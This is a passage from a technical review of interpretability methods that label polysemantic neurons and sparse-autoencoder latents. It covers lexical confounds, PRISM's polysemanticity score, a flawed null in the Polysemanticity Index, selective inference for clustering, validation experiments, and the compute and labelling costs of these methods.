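$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair, those that share only the word, only the meaning, both, or neither. The two effects are roughly additive, so if sharing a word raises similarity by $w$ and sharing a meaning raises it by $m$, then $R_{\text{lex}} = (w - m)/(w + m)$, and the word's share of the total, $w/(w + m)$, is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%. LLaMA-2-70B averages 0.45, so the word's share is almost three quarters.

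This design favours the word over its meaning, because it measures activations at the word itself. GPT-2's token embeddings, which the model looks up before it processes any context, have an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.71. The first layer's neurons score slightly higher, and those in every later layer score lower. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret the first layer's increase as a sign that the network amplifies word identity. The increase is larger in some models, such as LLaMA-2-13B, where the first layer scores 0.91 and the embeddings 0.82. But the GPT-2 figures also fit a simpler account, in which word identity enters with the input and fades as the network adds context. On either account, the word still matters more than its meaning in the last layer.

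### Latents that fire on both senses of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa also classified individual units. For each word, they took the difference between a unit's average activations on the two senses and divided it by the standard deviation within a sense. They call a unit sense-blind if the result is below 0.5 and sense-selective if it is above 2. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer of GPT-2 are sense-selective.

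The pattern also appears in sparse autoencoders. Among the latents that were active for a given word, 18% to 36% were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. Using a larger autoencoder didn't reduce this share. In the first layer of GPT-2, it was 31.7% with about 32,000 latents and 32.6% with about 128,000.

These are shares of the latents active for words with several meanings, not of all latents, and they include latents that don't respond to any particular word. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is latent 5132 in an autoencoder for GPT-2, which fires about equally on both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Its Neuronpedia label mentions intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the latent encodes word form, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, and a latent that fires so often will seem not to distinguish the senses of almost any word.

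The classification is also noisy, because each sense has only about ten sentences. If a unit's true difference were 0.8, the measured difference would fall below 0.5 by chance about a quarter of the time.

The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons is smaller than these percentages suggest. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers, which left about nine in ten as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

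### One trigger with two descriptions

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "bank" in any sense. An encoder will separate the texts about money from those about rivers, and the labeller may describe the clusters as "financial institutions" and "places beside rivers". Each description fits its excerpts, and the first will also score well on PRISM's test, because texts that a model writes about financial institutions usually contain the word "bank". But a reader of these descriptions would wrongly expect the neuron to fire on "lender" and "shore".

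Ait Hou and Hwa would count this neuron as monosemantic for a word form, and they argue that it is not evidence of superposition. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the neuron detects. But someone who plans to suppress the neuron to make the model talk less about finance would want to know about both contexts, because suppressing it may also affect the model's sentences about rivers.

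An experiment with ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a model's weights, supports this concern. Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word and measured how well the edit preserved its prediction for the other sense. Editing only sense-selective neurons scored 0.540 on their selectivity measure, compared with 0.519 for editing all neurons. The gain is small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

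A single description could serve both readers by naming the trigger and then its contexts, such as "the word 'bank', in texts about finance and about rivers". PRISM can't produce this because it describes each cluster in a separate request.

### PRISM's polysemanticity score

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* uses the similarity of a unit's descriptions to judge how polysemantic it is. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the embeddings of the $k$ descriptions, the score is the average over all pairs:

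$$P = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Five descriptions form ten pairs. The score's name is confusing because a high score means the descriptions are alike and the unit is probably monosemantic.

The score depends on how k-means divides the examples as well as on how many senses there are. Suppose a unit has two senses and five descriptions, and any two descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 if they cover the same sense and 0.3 if they don't. If four descriptions cover one sense and one covers the other, six pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.3, so the average is 0.66. If the split is three and two, the average is 0.54. The unit looks more polysemantic with the second split, although it has two senses in both cases.

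To check the score, Kopf and colleagues replaced each unit's descriptions with five random descriptions from other units. Similarity was clearly lower in three of the four models, so a unit's own descriptions have something in common in those models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the real descriptions often scored close to the random ones in every layer tested.

They interpret this as a sign that Llama's descriptions are more diverse. Its neurons may have many senses, but poor labels would produce the same result, because there is no reason to expect five wrong descriptions to resemble one another. Llama's descriptions also had an average AUC close to chance, which makes poor labels a serious possibility. Descriptions that agree may also be wrong. Gemma Scope's latents had the most similar descriptions of any model, but their average AUC was below chance.

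PRISM also uses the same encoder twice, first to separate the excerpts and then to compare their descriptions. K-means forms groups that differ as much as possible as measured by that encoder, which makes different descriptions more likely even when a unit has one trigger. Running PRISM on a set of texts that all contain the word "only" would give a better reference point than random descriptions, because it would show how low the score can go when there is a single trigger.

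### Human ratings of polysemanticity

Kopf and colleagues compared the polysemanticity score with a person's judgement for six units. A co-author worked from the same excerpts and highlighted tokens as the labeller, without seeing its descriptions. For each unit, the co-author described each of the five clusters and rated the unit on an 11-point scale from polysemantic to monosemantic. The paper reports a high correlation between these ratings and the score.

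With only six units, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and one person's ratings can't show whether other people would agree. The person's and the labeller's descriptions matched only in part. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the person also mentioned separation and encryption, and the labeller recollection and personal experiences. They agreed more closely on a second unit, which responds to units of time.

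A larger study of another measure also found fair agreement with human judgments. *CoE*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, describes each channel of an image model by its 15 most relevant image patches. GPT-4o gives each patch three short labels, and the score is the entropy of all the labels, which is higher when they are more varied. Across 300 pairs of channels, the score matched people's judgments of which channel was more polysemantic 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

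Both studies compare an automatic measure of variety with a person's impression of variety, but neither checks whether the unit makes the same distinctions. The patches for one of Yu and colleagues' channels show sharks, a monkey's face and keypads, and the channel's most common label is "blue". If blue is what activates the channel, the other labels raise the entropy without adding any senses.

### The three parts of the Polysemanticity Index

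Gupta and Kumar's 2025 Polysemanticity Index for image classifiers combines three kinds of evidence. The first, $S$, is the highest silhouette score that k-means achieves on CLIP embeddings of a channel's 50 most activating patches.

The second part, $Q$, measures whether the clusters match the classes of the images that the patches come from. If $y$ is the list of classes and $l$ the list of clusters, $Q$ is their normalised mutual information:

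$$Q = \frac{2\, I(y; l)}{H(y) + H(l)}$$

$H$ measures how varied a list is, and $I$ measures how much one list reveals about the other. $Q$ is 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one class and 0 if clusters and classes are independent.

The third part, $D$, uses CLIP to compare each cluster's average embedding with 1,602 text prompts. The gap between the two highest similarities shows how clearly one name fits the cluster. If they are 0.31 and 0.27, the gap is 0.04. $D$ is the average gap over all clusters. Gupta and Kumar present it as a measure of how distinct the clusters are, but the formula doesn't compare the clusters' names with each other, so two clusters that both match "dog" could still score well.

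Each part can be above zero by chance. For example, if all 50 patches come from different classes and form two equal clusters, $Q$ is 0.30 for any assignment of patches to clusters. Gupta and Kumar therefore compare each score $X$ with 20 values from randomised data (a null), which have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma}$$

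A result of 0.5 means chance level. The index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$, so a channel at chance on all three parts scores 0.125.

| Part | What it measures | How the null randomises the data |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Separation of clusters | Rotates the embeddings |
| $Q$ | Match with image classes | Shuffles the cluster assignments |
| $D$ | Clarity of each cluster's name | Uses unrelated text or shuffles the text embeddings |

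The null for $Q$ works in the example above, because shuffling leaves the value at 0.30 and $\hat{Q}$ is 0.5. But in general it tests only whether the clusters are related to the content of the images. If a channel responds only to grass, and its patches come from pictures of cows and golfers, CLIP will probably separate the cow patches from the golfer patches, and the clusters will match the classes even though the channel has only one trigger.

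None of the index's three parts, $S$, $Q$ and $D$, uses the channel's activation once the patches have been selected. Someone could pick 25 photographs of dogs and 25 of cars by hand and get high values for all three without any neuron. The index therefore measures how neatly a set of pictures divides into nameable groups.

### Why the geometric null fails

The null for $S$ doesn't remove the structure that $S$ measures. A rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so for any two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$

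$$\lVert Rz_i - Rz_j \rVert^2 = (z_i - z_j)^\top R^\top R\,(z_i - z_j) = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2$$

The real and rotated scores therefore differ only because of k-means's random starts, so the real score is another draw from the null distribution. A channel's real score should exceed a score from its own null about half the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5.

Gupta and Kumar report an AUC of 1.000 for $\hat{S}$ in the network's last stage and 0.960 in the stage before it, but the procedure they describe can't produce these figures. They attribute the near-perfect result to the rotations destroying geometric structure, although they also state that rotations preserve distances.

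One possible explanation is that the code rotates each patch's embedding separately. That would give 50 random directions in 512 dimensions, which would be nearly perpendicular to one another and form no clusters. Almost any set of real pictures, even of a single concept, would have more structure. Perfect separation would then be possible even if the channel had only one sense. A more useful null would draw 50 points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the real embeddings.

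The problem affects the whole index, which separates real channels from their nulls with an AUC of 0.987 in the last stage and 0.940 in the one before. The other two parts also separate them in the last stage, with AUCs of 0.934 for $\hat{Q}$ and 0.874 for $\hat{D}$. Gupta and Kumar conclude that later channels are more polysemantic, but later channels also respond more to whole objects, so their patches may simply match image classes better.

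### Swapping image patches

Gupta and Kumar also ran an experiment that does measure the channel's response. They chose 10 channels with high scores, replaced the most activating patch in an image and recorded the change in activation:

| Change to the image | Effect on activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Rises by 0.15 on average |
| Patch from another cluster of the same channel | Falls |
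| Patch from an unrelated channel | Falls |
| Patch from the same cluster in a different position | Almost no change |

A fifth test altered a different region of the image and also produced no comparable rise. Patches from the same cluster differed significantly from every control.

Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that each cluster contains a feature that activates the channel. The fall in activation for patches from another cluster is hard to reconcile with that reading, because those patches are also among the channel's 50 most activating. If the channel responded to both kinds, either should activate it strongly. The fall is probably due to the surroundings, since a patch of foliage in a picture of columns may look out of place and leave visible edges, whereas another column fits in. A monosemantic channel that is sensitive to context could show the same pattern.

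The experiment also didn't include channels with low scores, so it can't show whether clusters matter more in the channels the index selects than in other channels.

### How much the index depends on its settings

$D$ depends heavily on the choice of text encoder. Gupta and Kumar calculated it for 200 neurons with two versions of CLIP's text encoder, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.21. They acknowledge that distinctness depends on the model that supplies the concepts.

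The rankings also depend on the number of patches. The rank correlation with the 50-patch ranking was 0.21 for 10 patches and 0.42 for 40. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust to reasonable changes, but 0.42 is low when four fifths of the patches are the same. The failed null could contribute to this instability. If the rotated scores differ only because k-means starts randomly, $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it can turn a trivial difference into a large $z$.

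### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Even with a sensible null, a test can mislead if it treats clusters as groups chosen in advance. For example, if 1,000 numbers come from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, k-means with $k = 2$ will split them near 0. The two halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8, a difference of about 42 standard errors in an ordinary test. This difference exists because the algorithm put low numbers in one group and high numbers in the other.

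Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show the same problem in biological data. They took 600 immune cells of one type, divided them into three clusters by gene activity, and tested each pair of clusters for a difference. They then repeated this with 200 cells from each of three types. The table compares an ordinary test with one that they designed for clusters:

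| Data | p-values from an ordinary test | p-values from their test |
|---|---|---|
| One cell type | All below $10^{-307}$ | 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 |
| Three cell types | All below $10^{-307}$ | All below $10^{-27}$ |

The ordinary test gives the same result whether or not the groups are real. Chen and Witten (2022) found in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* that ordinary tests also produce too many false positives when k-means forms the groups.

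The problem is less serious when the groups are more clearly separated. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated data and calculated 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. With no real groups, the intervals contained the true difference only 37% of the time. That share rose to 86% with moderately separated groups and 91% with well-separated ones.

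Holding out some examples doesn't solve the problem by itself, because assigning them to clusters by their embeddings and then comparing those same embeddings uses the data twice. In the bell-curve example, if the cut is found with half of the numbers and applied to the other half, the two groups in the other half will again have means near −0.8 and 0.8.

The test from Gao and colleagues corrects for the clustering step. It calculates how often a difference this large would occur if the true means were equal, counting only data sets that would produce the same clusters. This makes the test less likely to report a difference. In data on penguins, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of one species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the ordinary test), but it also missed differences between three pairs of clusters from different species.

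Another remedy, called data thinning, makes two independent versions of every measurement. If $Y$ has normally distributed noise with a known variance $\sigma^2$, one draws extra noise $\zeta$ with variance $\sigma^2/4$ and computes

$$Y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y - \zeta$$

A researcher can form clusters with $Y_1$ and test them with $Y_2$.

Both methods are hard to apply to text embeddings, which may not be normally distributed and whose covariance is unknown. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) studies the second difficulty and finds that estimating the covariance trades protection against false positives for the ability to detect real groups.

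A valid test for clusters in the embeddings would not show whether those clusters are different senses of the unit. Selective inference can reject clusters that the algorithm cut from one continuous cloud of points, but it can't reject clusters that reflect a real difference between texts unrelated to the unit. For example, if a neuron fires on the word "only" in both tenancy agreements and recipes, the two clusters would pass the test because the documents differ, even though the neuron responds to the same word in both.

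### Stability across encoders and samples

A quick first check is to cluster the same examples with several encoders. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of examples belongs together. It is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones. Low agreement suggests that the clusters depend on the encoder. High agreement is weaker evidence that the clusters are senses, because most text encoders will separate text about money from text about rivers. The comparison is more informative if one encoding comes from the model under study, such as attributions to earlier layers.

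Another check is to split the examples randomly into two halves, cluster each half, and use each set of cluster centres to assign all the examples to clusters. The same index then measures how well the two assignments agree. If the embeddings form a round cloud, k-means can cut it about equally well in any direction, so the assignments will probably differ. But k-means can cut a long cloud in the same place every time, even if the cloud has no gap. Instability is therefore a reason to doubt that the clusters are senses, but stable clusters may still not be senses.

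### Changing the trigger and keeping the topic

The strongest tests use the unit's activation as the outcome. Held-out examples are useful if they include texts on which the unit doesn't fire. For the description "financial institutions", one could collect new texts about finance and compare those with and without the word "bank". If the unit fires on 90% of the texts with the word and 2% of those without it, the topic isn't what makes it fire.

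Minimal edits give more control. One can write "To deposit the cheque, she walked to the bank" and change only the errand, to "To launch the canoe". The clue has to come before "bank", because a neuron in a model like GPT-2 can't respond to later words. One can also keep the errand and replace "bank" with "lender" or "shore". This applies Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison to a single unit, and different kinds of unit should give different results:

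| Test text | Responds to the word "bank" | Responds to finance | Responds to finance and to riversides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" after the cheque | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "bank" after the canoe | Fires | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| "lender" after the cheque | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |
| "shore" after the canoe | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |

The first and third units both fire on "bank" in either setting, so clustering could give them the same two descriptions, but the last two rows distinguish them. A researcher would need perhaps 20 versions of each text, with different people and errands, to check that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.

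### Units with known senses

Researchers can also measure how often a method finds false senses by building units whose triggers they know. A program can serve as the unit, since clustering methods need only a list of texts and activations. Three kinds would cover the main errors:

| Artificial unit | Correct number of senses | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on "only" in any text | 1 | Splitting one trigger by topic |
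| Fires on oven temperatures and on "grandmother" in food blogs | 2 | Merging two triggers that share a topic |
| Fires on recipes and on chess games | 2 | Missing a sense when the topics differ |

PRISM's five descriptions of the first unit should all refer to "only". If they refer to contracts, recipes and football instead, descriptions like these can't be evidence that a real neuron has several senses. Repeating the test with many words would give a false-split rate for each encoder and each value of $k$. Real units also respond weakly to many other inputs, so a method that fails on these simple artificial units is unlikely to do better on a language model.

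## What the extra descriptions cost

Writing several descriptions per unit adds to four kinds of cost, but only two of them grow much with the number of clusters, $k$.

| Cost | What it consists of | Growth with $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Running the corpus through the model | None |
| Embedding and clustering | Encoding the excerpts and grouping the vectors | Very little |
| Labelling and scoring | Requests to language models | Roughly proportional |
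| Reading | The time people spend on the descriptions | Proportional, unless someone merges duplicates |

Doubling the number of clusters doubles the work k-means does per round, but grouping 1,000 vectors is still quick. The labelling work also grows, because PRISM sends the labeller 20 more excerpts for each added cluster.

### PRISM's running time

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that sampling, clustering and writing five descriptions takes about nine minutes per unit on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Generating the test texts takes about three more minutes. The paper describes this step as generating ten sentences per unit, but its scoring uses ten texts per description. If the three minutes cover only one description, five would take 15 minutes.

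If PRISM repeated all the work for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, describing them would take

$$\frac{307{,}200 \times 9}{60} \approx 46{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or more than five years on one A100. The test texts would add between 15,000 and 77,000 hours, depending on what the three minutes cover. Some of this is probably waiting time, because Gemini runs on Google's machines and the A100 has little to do until it answers.

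### Work that many units can share

The 46,000 hours is an upper estimate. GPT-2 XL computes the activations of all its neurons when it processes an excerpt, so one pass over the corpus can supply examples for every neuron.

Suppose the corpus has a million excerpts of 512 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about three billion operations per token, or $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ for the whole corpus. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about three and a half hours. Sampling from the top 1% of excerpts later requires storing 10,000 excerpt IDs and activations per neuron, or about 25 gigabytes across all neurons.

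Neurons can also share embeddings, because PRISM's encoder receives only the text. The neurons' samples total 307 million excerpts, but the corpus contains only a million different ones. Embedding each of these once would take another few hours, since the encoder is about as large as GPT-2 XL.

Vectors that depend on the unit are harder to share across units. Neuron embeddings still take little compute, because a program can save the vector entering the layer and multiply it by each neuron's weights. Attributions require a backward pass for every pair of unit and example. With 100 examples per neuron, that is about 31 million passes.

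Foote collected examples for every neuron in GPT-2 small in a few hours on one GPU, using a basic program that could probably be much faster. If "a few" means three, that is 0.3 seconds for each of the 36,864 neurons, compared with 540 seconds for PRISM. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-2 small has about a twelfth of GPT-2 XL's parameters and Foote used only 10,000 texts. Foote's time also excludes clustering, and the method writes no descriptions. But the method needs no external encoder, and Foote's run shows that collecting examples for a whole model can take little compute.

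### The price of labels

In three papers, a single label costs less than one cent. Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling with Llama 3.1 70B at $200 per million latents, or $0.0002 each. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives about the same price per label for GPT-4o mini and about $0.003 for GPT-4o. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled 540 latents with GPT-4.1 for about $5, or $0.009 each.

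These prices aren't directly comparable with PRISM's GPU time, so the next table compares what different designs cost with the same three labellers. It shows the cost of labelling all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL at Google's batch prices for December 2026. The single-label design follows Paulo and colleagues, who gave their labeller 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each.

| Design | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
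|---|---|---|---|
| One label from 40 short excerpts | $94 | $220 | $600 |
| Five labels, each from 20 short excerpts | $320 | $740 | $2,000 |
| Five labels, each from 20 excerpts of 512 tokens (PRISM) | $2,500 | $6,300 | $16,800 |

The estimates assume 500 tokens of instructions per request and 30 tokens per description. They leave out the marks around activating tokens and any hidden reasoning, which Google bills as output. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027.

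PRISM's labels cost about 28 times as much as single labels, mostly because of its long excerpts. With short excerpts, five labels cost about three times as much as one. Short excerpts should be enough for a neuron that fires on isolated words, though a labeller may need more text to recognise a topic or a style.

Even the highest figure in the table is small compared with $92,000, the cost of 46,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 per hour. Sharing the activation pass therefore saves far more than choosing a cheaper labeller.

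### Scoring and refinement

Testing labels usually costs more than writing them. PRISM's test needs 50 generated texts per unit, which total up to 25,600 tokens. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, that would cost up to $14,700 for all of GPT-2 XL's neurons, more than twice the cost of writing the five labels.

Scoring also costs more than labeling in single-label pipelines. In detection, a common test, a model reads a label and judges which excerpts activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 excerpts per latent costs $588 per 100,000 latents, while the labels cost $20. In the study of language-specific latents, $45 of the $50 spent went to scoring.

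NeuronScope refines each cluster's description over up to five rounds of eight candidates, so it scores up to 40 candidates per cluster, or about 200 for a Llama neuron with five clusters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead may rule out describing every neuron in a model.

In Chen's experiments, a simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B, as NeuronScope's is, processed 11,590 texts in 2 hours and 10 minutes on one H200 GPU. At that speed, scoring 200 candidates on ten texts each would take about 22 minutes per neuron. A program that kept the GPU busier could be much faster, because Chen's GPU was busy only 4.6% of the time.

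Using an agent to test hypotheses also costs much more and takes much longer than generating a single label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured both on 26 latents with GPT-4o mini. Their agent, FeatureExplainer, cost $0.0061 and took 176 seconds per latent, compared with $0.0002 and 7 seconds for a single label. Their projection of $0.12 per latent with GPT-5.4 is probably too low, because the same projection gives only a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini.

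### The reader's time

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that the main bottleneck has moved from learning latents to finding the relevant ones, since people can examine only a small fraction by hand. They gave one description to each of 36,864 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. With five per latent, they would have had more than 184,000 descriptions to organise.

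Most uses of the descriptions take longer when each unit has more of them. At five seconds per description, auditing 1,000 units takes 1.4 hours with one description per unit and 7 hours with five. In a circuit diagram, a path through three units with five descriptions each has 125 possible readings.

Searches also return more false matches. Suppose a search matches 1% of irrelevant descriptions. It would return about 3,100 irrelevant neurons from GPT-2 XL with one label per neuron, and about 15,000 with five independent descriptions per neuron. But someone searching for chess will find the recipe and chess neuron only if one of its descriptions mentions chess.

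Near-duplicate descriptions take time to read without adding information. For one unit in PRISM's human study, almost all of the five descriptions mention units of time. Merging similar descriptions would shorten the list, but it can also hide real differences.

Grouping descriptions from different units by theme only partly helps. The PRISM paper sorts descriptions from GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 small into 50 themes per model and uses Gemini to name them. It shows 20 themes for each model, and four of each 20 are unnamed because Gemini did not produce a concise name.

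A single label isn't always quicker to read than several short ones. One of Marcílio-Jr and Eler's labels is about 50 words long and covers file extensions, abbreviations and ordinary words such as "eyes" and "nasal". Five short phrases might be easier to follow.

### Clustering only where the label fails

Many units may not need five descriptions. It takes less work to write one label for every unit, score it on new texts, and cluster the unit's examples only if the label predicts activation poorly. The extra descriptions are worth keeping only if they improve prediction on another set of texts.

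With Gemini 3.8 Flash, writing one label and testing it by detection costs about $0.0075 per unit. Writing PRISM's five labels and testing each one costs about $0.055. If a share $p$ of units goes on to clustering, the average cost is

$$0.0075 + 0.055\,p$$

At $p = 0.2$, clustering only the selected units costs about $0.018, a third of the cost of clustering every unit. Selection saves money as long as fewer than about 86% of units need clustering.

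The saving depends on using long excerpts and testing every description. With short excerpts, five labels cost $0.0024 per unit, less than the initial test, so someone who doesn't need scores would save money by labelling every cluster straight away.

A cheaper test would make selection more attractive. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings of the label and the excerpts to find bad labels that researchers can then refine. This costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection.

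Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The projected cost of detection is $32 for 425,984 latents, with fewer excerpts per latent. On 50 latents, Jev's average accuracy was 0.80 with the correct labels and 0.50 (chance) with shuffled ones.

Some tests would be a poor basis for selection. In fuzzing, a model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. Chen reconstructed the marks for 500 latents and found that a rule checking only whether the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838. A high fuzzing score may therefore be weak evidence that the label is accurate. Detection avoids this shortcut because its excerpts have no marks.

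Detection scoring can still pass units with poor labels. For the neuron that fires on 80 recipes and 20 chess games, suppose the score is the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on non-activating texts. With the label "recipes", a perfect judge accepts 80% of the activating texts and rejects all the non-activating ones, so the score is 0.90. With the label "numbers and codes", the judge accepts every activating text and only about 2% of random others, so the score is 0.99. A cutoff of 0.8 would pass both labels, although "recipes" omits the chess games and "numbers and codes" is far too broad.

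Including non-activating texts that resemble the label, such as phone numbers and postcodes, would expose the broad label. For the narrow label, one could cluster only the activating texts that the judge rejected. Here they would all be chess games, so one extra description would be enough.

There seems to be no published test of clustering only the badly labelled units. The closest experiment concerns which latents to evaluate. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. They gave a language model four excerpts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Of 141 latents, 17 passed.

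They then checked whether a cheap filter could have found these latents in advance. The filter kept latents that reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder from different random starts. It selected 17 latents, nine of which passed. It missed the other eight of the 17 passing latents, including four of the five that respond to functional sites in proteins. The filter cut the language-model cost per passing latent by a factor of 5.2, but that figure excludes the cost of training the extra autoencoders.

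A simpler filter kept latents that fire mostly on one amino acid. It selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17, though Jedryszek and Crook chose it after seeing the results on the same latents. Both filters are meant to find latents that are easy to interpret, whereas selective clustering would use more compute on the difficult ones. Still, the experiment shows that a low-compute filter can miss almost all latents of a particular kind.

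Selective clustering works only if the units with low-scoring labels are the ones that clustering improves. A pilot could test this by clustering 500 randomly chosen units and checking whether the score of a unit's first label predicts how much coverage the extra descriptions add. At $0.055 per unit, the labels and tests would cost under $30. The rest of the pilot would take about 75 GPU-hours, even at PRISM's original speed.
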